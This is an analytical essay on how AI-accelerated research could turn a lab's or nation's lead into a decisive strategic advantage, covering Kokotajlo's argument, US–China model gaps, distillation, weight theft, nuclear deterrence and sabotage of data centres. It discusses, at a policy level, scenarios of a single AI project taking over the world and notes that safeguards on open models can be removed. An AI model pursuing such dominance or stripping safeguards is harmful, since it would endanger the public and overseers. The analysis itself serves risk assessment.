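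The danger can appear suddenly even if AI improves gradually. Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install a security patch, and attackers need 40 days after the patch's release to work out how to exploit the flaw. The organisation is protected ten days before the attackers are ready. If AI cuts the attackers' work to four days, each patch leaves the organisation exposed for 26 days to an attack that human hackers could have designed. To avoid this, the organisation would have to install patches in less than four days. That means changing how it tests and approves new software, which usually takes much longer than getting access to a better model.

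## How long a lead lasts and what it can buy

When the leader's research speeds up, a lead of the same number of months represents much more progress. Suppose a rival is seven months behind, which is how far Chinese AI models have trailed American ones on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The leader then automates its research and works ten times as fast, while the rival continues at the old pace. Seven months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader was when it automated. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old pace.

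The gap widens by nine months every month while the rival works at the old pace. Once the rival reaches the leader's old position, it may be able to automate its own research too. If it then works ten times as fast, the gap stops growing at 70 months of old-pace progress, which the rival can now cover in seven months.

The figure of 70 months assumes that the speed-up is sudden, that the rival copies nothing and that plenty is left to discover. Other assumptions make the advantage much smaller:

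| What happens | Leader's advantage after seven months, in old-pace progress |
|---|---|
| Research becomes ten times faster at once | 70 months |
| Speed rises steadily to tenfold over one year | 25 months |
| Speed rises steadily to tenfold over three years | 13 months |
| Tenfold at once, but the rival obtains every result three months later | 30 months |
| Tenfold at once, but the leader returns to the old pace after 30 months' worth of progress | 34 months |

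The last case could arise if further progress needed a new generation of chips or a slow physical experiment. The leader would hit the limit after three months and advance at the normal pace for the next four months. If it could make no further progress, a rival working at the old pace would catch up 37 months after the speed-up began.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that someone could gain such an advantage even if AI improves gradually and in many places at once. People who expect this kind of progress often conclude the opposite. Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument Paul Christiano's view that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single AI project could take over the world, if it chose to, at 30 percent or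 more.

Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer designs soon made those steamships obsolete too. By "obsolete" he meant that one new ship could defeat all the old ones combined. Aircraft thirty years newer than their opponents would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. Small, technologically advanced countries had repeatedly beaten huge empires. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did then.

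Some of these analogies are weaker than they look. Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in the world of 1910, but its tanks and aircraft would have needed more fuel and better steel than the industry of 1910 could supply. The United States failed to achieve its political aims in Afghanistan after invading in 2001, even though many of its opponents' heavier weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The thirty-year figure also comes from great powers, and a company with the same lead would start with far fewer people and no army.

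Kokotajlo argued that a single project can take the lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. In his model, each project can use all published innovations plus the ones it has kept secret, so the project with the most secrets has the most innovations to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, because the people and institutions involved would still be human.

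He later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that this argument was mistaken because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He gives the example of two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If a strong wind, representing discoveries that everyone can use, pushes both cars forward, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks.

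Suppose a leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. Then research everywhere becomes ten times faster. The leader now gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from public sources and 10 from its own secret work. The rival gains the same 90 and finds 9 of its own. After a year the leader is 31 ideas ahead, but the rival could gain that many in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need about 300 secret ideas.

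Kokotajlo still believes that faster progress reduces the lead needed for domination. But he no longer believes that a leader would easily keep such a lead, unless it produced a large share of all progress itself. He suggests that a corporation would probably have a large enough share if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

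His correction makes it very important who owns the AI researchers. A company can extend its lead by using its AI researchers only on its own projects, whereas renting the same AI to everyone speeds up its rivals too. AI companies have a strong reason to rent out their AI, since they need the revenue to pay for chips. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years, but this would be harder in a fast-growing economy, where competitors who sold their technology could reinvest the profits.

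### The American lead over China

Current estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to about a year. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was about two months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese model matched an American one released six months earlier.

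Later that month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which placed above one of Anthropic's leading models in a popular ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated the gap from two indexes and got very different answers.

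| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests reported by DeepSeek | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests, overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests, hacking | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On one mathematics test in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. An average dominated by easy tests will therefore make the gap look small. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March (Business Today, 2026), but even a small difference in scores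 can take months to close.

Most of these estimates also measure the gap backward, as the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A lead, as defined here, is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 estimates that Chinese companies will match Claude Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its release in April 2026. That is about twice the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3 on the same index.

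The two measures agree when both sides advance at the same steady pace, but differ if the leader speeds up. In the example of the tenfold speed-up, the backward-looking measure stays at seven months for the first seven months, because the rival is still passing through levels the leader reached before it accelerated. By the end of that time, the rival would need 70 months at its present pace to reach the leader's current level. A government that followed only the usual backward-looking estimates would miss this tenfold increase in the lead.

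Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. The gap may not keep shrinking, though. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricted chip exports and cracked down on the copying of American models. The length of the lead may also matter less than what happens during it. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind, a smaller gap than before, but adds that "the months are denser now".

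### How rivals catch up

One way for a weaker company to catch up is distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

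Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation helps. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an American official who says Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. scaling01 mentions other factors, including that followers can see which methods and abilities are worth pursuing and can train their models specifically for well-known tests.

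Distillation can copy only the abilities that a stronger model shows to outsiders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness, since American companies block many hacking requests and this leaves fewer answers to copy. If this is right, a company that kept its best AI systems for doing research internal would deprive its rivals of one of their main ways to catch up.

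A spy could still remove the leader's software advantage all at once by copying its trained model, which is a set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways attackers might get such files. But a thief also needs chips to run the model. With a tenth as many chips as the leader, it can run about a tenth as many AI researchers. If the duplication parameter λ is 0.5, together they will work at about a third of the leader's pace, and even more slowly if their experiments need the same chips.

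An advantage in speed and parallelism is harder to steal than a clever idea, because the thief also needs hardware to match the leader's. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in limits on its Chinese competitors, argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, although Chinese companies are not far behind in the intelligence of their models. If AI systems take over research, the lead in computing power may help widen the lead in intelligence.

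Publication and independent discovery also shorten leads. Rivals with similar knowledge often reach the same result at about the same time. Handel observed this about weapons, and it happened when OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Secrecy keeps rivals from reading a result but not from discovering it themselves, and knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look.

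### What a national AI project could add

A government could try to lengthen its lead with a crash program. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated what the United States could achieve if it pooled private companies' computing power and spent as large a share of its economy as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon program. At the peak of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8 percent of national output. The same share today would be $244 billion a year.

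One analysis estimated that a project that put all the companies' chips under one organisation and received extra help, if it had started in 2025, could have trained a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Combining the chips would account for roughly one of those years even without the extra help.

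The estimate covers computing power, and the resulting gain in ability might be smaller. Companies usually run a series of medium-sized experiments before a very large training run, and each one takes time. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. They also warn that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt such a project, could cut off the supply of chips.

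Two years is more than three times the typical gap between American and Chinese models, but only about a third of the 70 months from the tenfold speed-up. The project would also be hard to hide, because it would need the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. China would have time to respond with its own program.

### The case that a lead could be decisive

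The best-known case that a short lead could be decisive is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would compress decades of military research into a few years. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had technology perhaps twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed the Iraqi army with very few losses. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

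His argument relies on AI that thinks better than people, but a speed advantage alone could produce a similar gap if it lasted long enough. If the rival stayed at the old pace throughout, a leader that started seven months ahead and did all relevant research ten times as fast would be twenty years ahead after about 26 months and thirty years ahead after about 39. At a hundred times the rival's speed, the leader would be twenty years ahead in less than three months.

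These figures describe knowledge, which has to be turned into equipment before an army can fight with it. Suppose a new weapon takes five years to design and five more to produce and introduce. If design becomes ten times faster, the total falls from ten years to five and a half. The leader gains four and a half years on each such weapon, much less than a tenfold speedup suggests. Automated factories could shorten the second stage, but they have to be built first. In the radar programs of the Second World War, getting equipment into service often took longer than developing it.

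Software is the main exception, because copying a program takes almost no time. A lead in research could therefore help in cyber warfare long before it produced new aircraft or missiles. But an attack on computer networks would probably not disarm a country that had prepared to fight without them.

### Nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons can survive a large technological disadvantage if it has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after an enemy attacks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove that protection. Better sensors might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and improved missile defences might stop any remaining missiles.

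In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), a Foreign Affairs essay, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that even very capable AI would let a state escape the threat of retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its opponent's weapons at once, or disable the systems that command them, and it could not rehearse the whole attack in realistic conditions. The opponent could meanwhile add decoys, move its weapons more often or build more of them.

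A first strike meant to prevent nuclear retaliation would have to be extremely reliable. If a country has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 13 percent. Even if missile defences then had a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving weapon, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one got through, and one could destroy a city. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a single undetected submarine might carry dozens of warheads.

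More researchers could help with parts of this problem, such as analysing sensor data or finding flaws in command systems, but they could not make seawater transparent to radar. They would also have trouble testing a missile defence against decoys they had never seen. The country under attack has an easier task, because only a few of its weapons need to survive. These obstacles are smaller if that country has a small arsenal and no submarines.

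The leading country's government might also trust its AI researchers' simulations too much and launch a disarming attack that fails. The other side could overestimate the chances of such an attack too. Fearing for its arsenal, it might order its forces to launch as soon as they received warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous. A lead could therefore undermine deterrence without making a successful first strike possible.

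### Sabotage before the lead grows

A rival that expects to be defenceless in two years has a reason to act now. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, develop this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They agree that a monopoly on superintelligence could be decisive, so they doubt that other states would allow one. Rivals could disrupt training runs with hidden cyberattacks and, if that failed, attack power plants or data centres.

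"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If each major power knows that a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage, it may decide not to try. The threat is somewhat plausible because big data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

Stopping the leader by force depends on rivals recognising the danger in time. A company's research may speed up by a few percent each week, which is less obvious than a nuclear launch. Spies would have to notice the change, and their government would have to believe them and accept the risk of war. If this took seven months, a leader with a tenfold speed-up would already have done 70 months of research at the normal pace. A government that struck earlier might destroy a harmless project and start a war over a mistaken estimate.

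Sabotage also becomes less effective if the leader spreads its AI researchers across many data centres. Experiments with AI teams suggest that many small groups can work well in parallel, so a research workforce may be easier to disperse than a single large training run. But dispersed data centres still need chips and electricity, and saboteurs can attack those supplies.

A rival might respond to a lead by speeding up its own program, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima. The United States did not use its four years of atomic monopoly to prevent this. To make a temporary lead permanent, a leader would have to be able and willing to stop its rivals from catching up. Many governments would hesitate to start a war to do that, especially while their advantage existed mostly on paper.

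### Harm without dominance

Even if a lead wouldn't be decisive, it could still create smaller dangers. An attacker could close hospitals or cut off a city's electricity without being able to defeat a nuclear power. It only has to move faster than its targets, as the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 showed.

The American lead gives defenders some warning. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. When a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, defenders therefore have roughly four months before criminals can run something similar on their own machines. A software company can do a lot in that time, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years can do much less.

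Hacking skills may take longer to spread. In CAISI's tests, models tried to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview achieved 57 percent of the possible results and GLM-5.2 21 percent. But GLM-5.2 never refused this type of task, and anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3 later did better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not block this kind of work either.

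The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was only months away. Governments can prepare for a danger they see coming, but they can see much less when the most capable systems exist only inside companies.

AI companies already normally wait a short time before announcing an internal result. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. A six-week delay matters little at the usual pace of research. If research ran ten times as fast, a company could make as much progress in those six weeks as it used to make in 14 months, before outsiders knew the first model existed.

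Companies may withhold their best models for good reasons. scaling01 believes that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because they were unsure which hacking and weapons-related abilities they could legally release. Keeping such a model private protects the public from misuse, but it also makes outside estimates of the company's lead too low. If the company uses the model for its own research, it can increase that lead while its public products barely change.

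Government testing usually starts too late to catch a sudden acceleration in AI research. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, which is quick by ordinary standards. If research were ten times as fast, the developer could make as much progress in those 22 days as it now makes in more than seven months. Testing a model before release would help, but a company can use a model internally for months without planning to release it. To detect an acceleration, a government would need regular information about what companies' internal models can do and how much of the research those models carry out.
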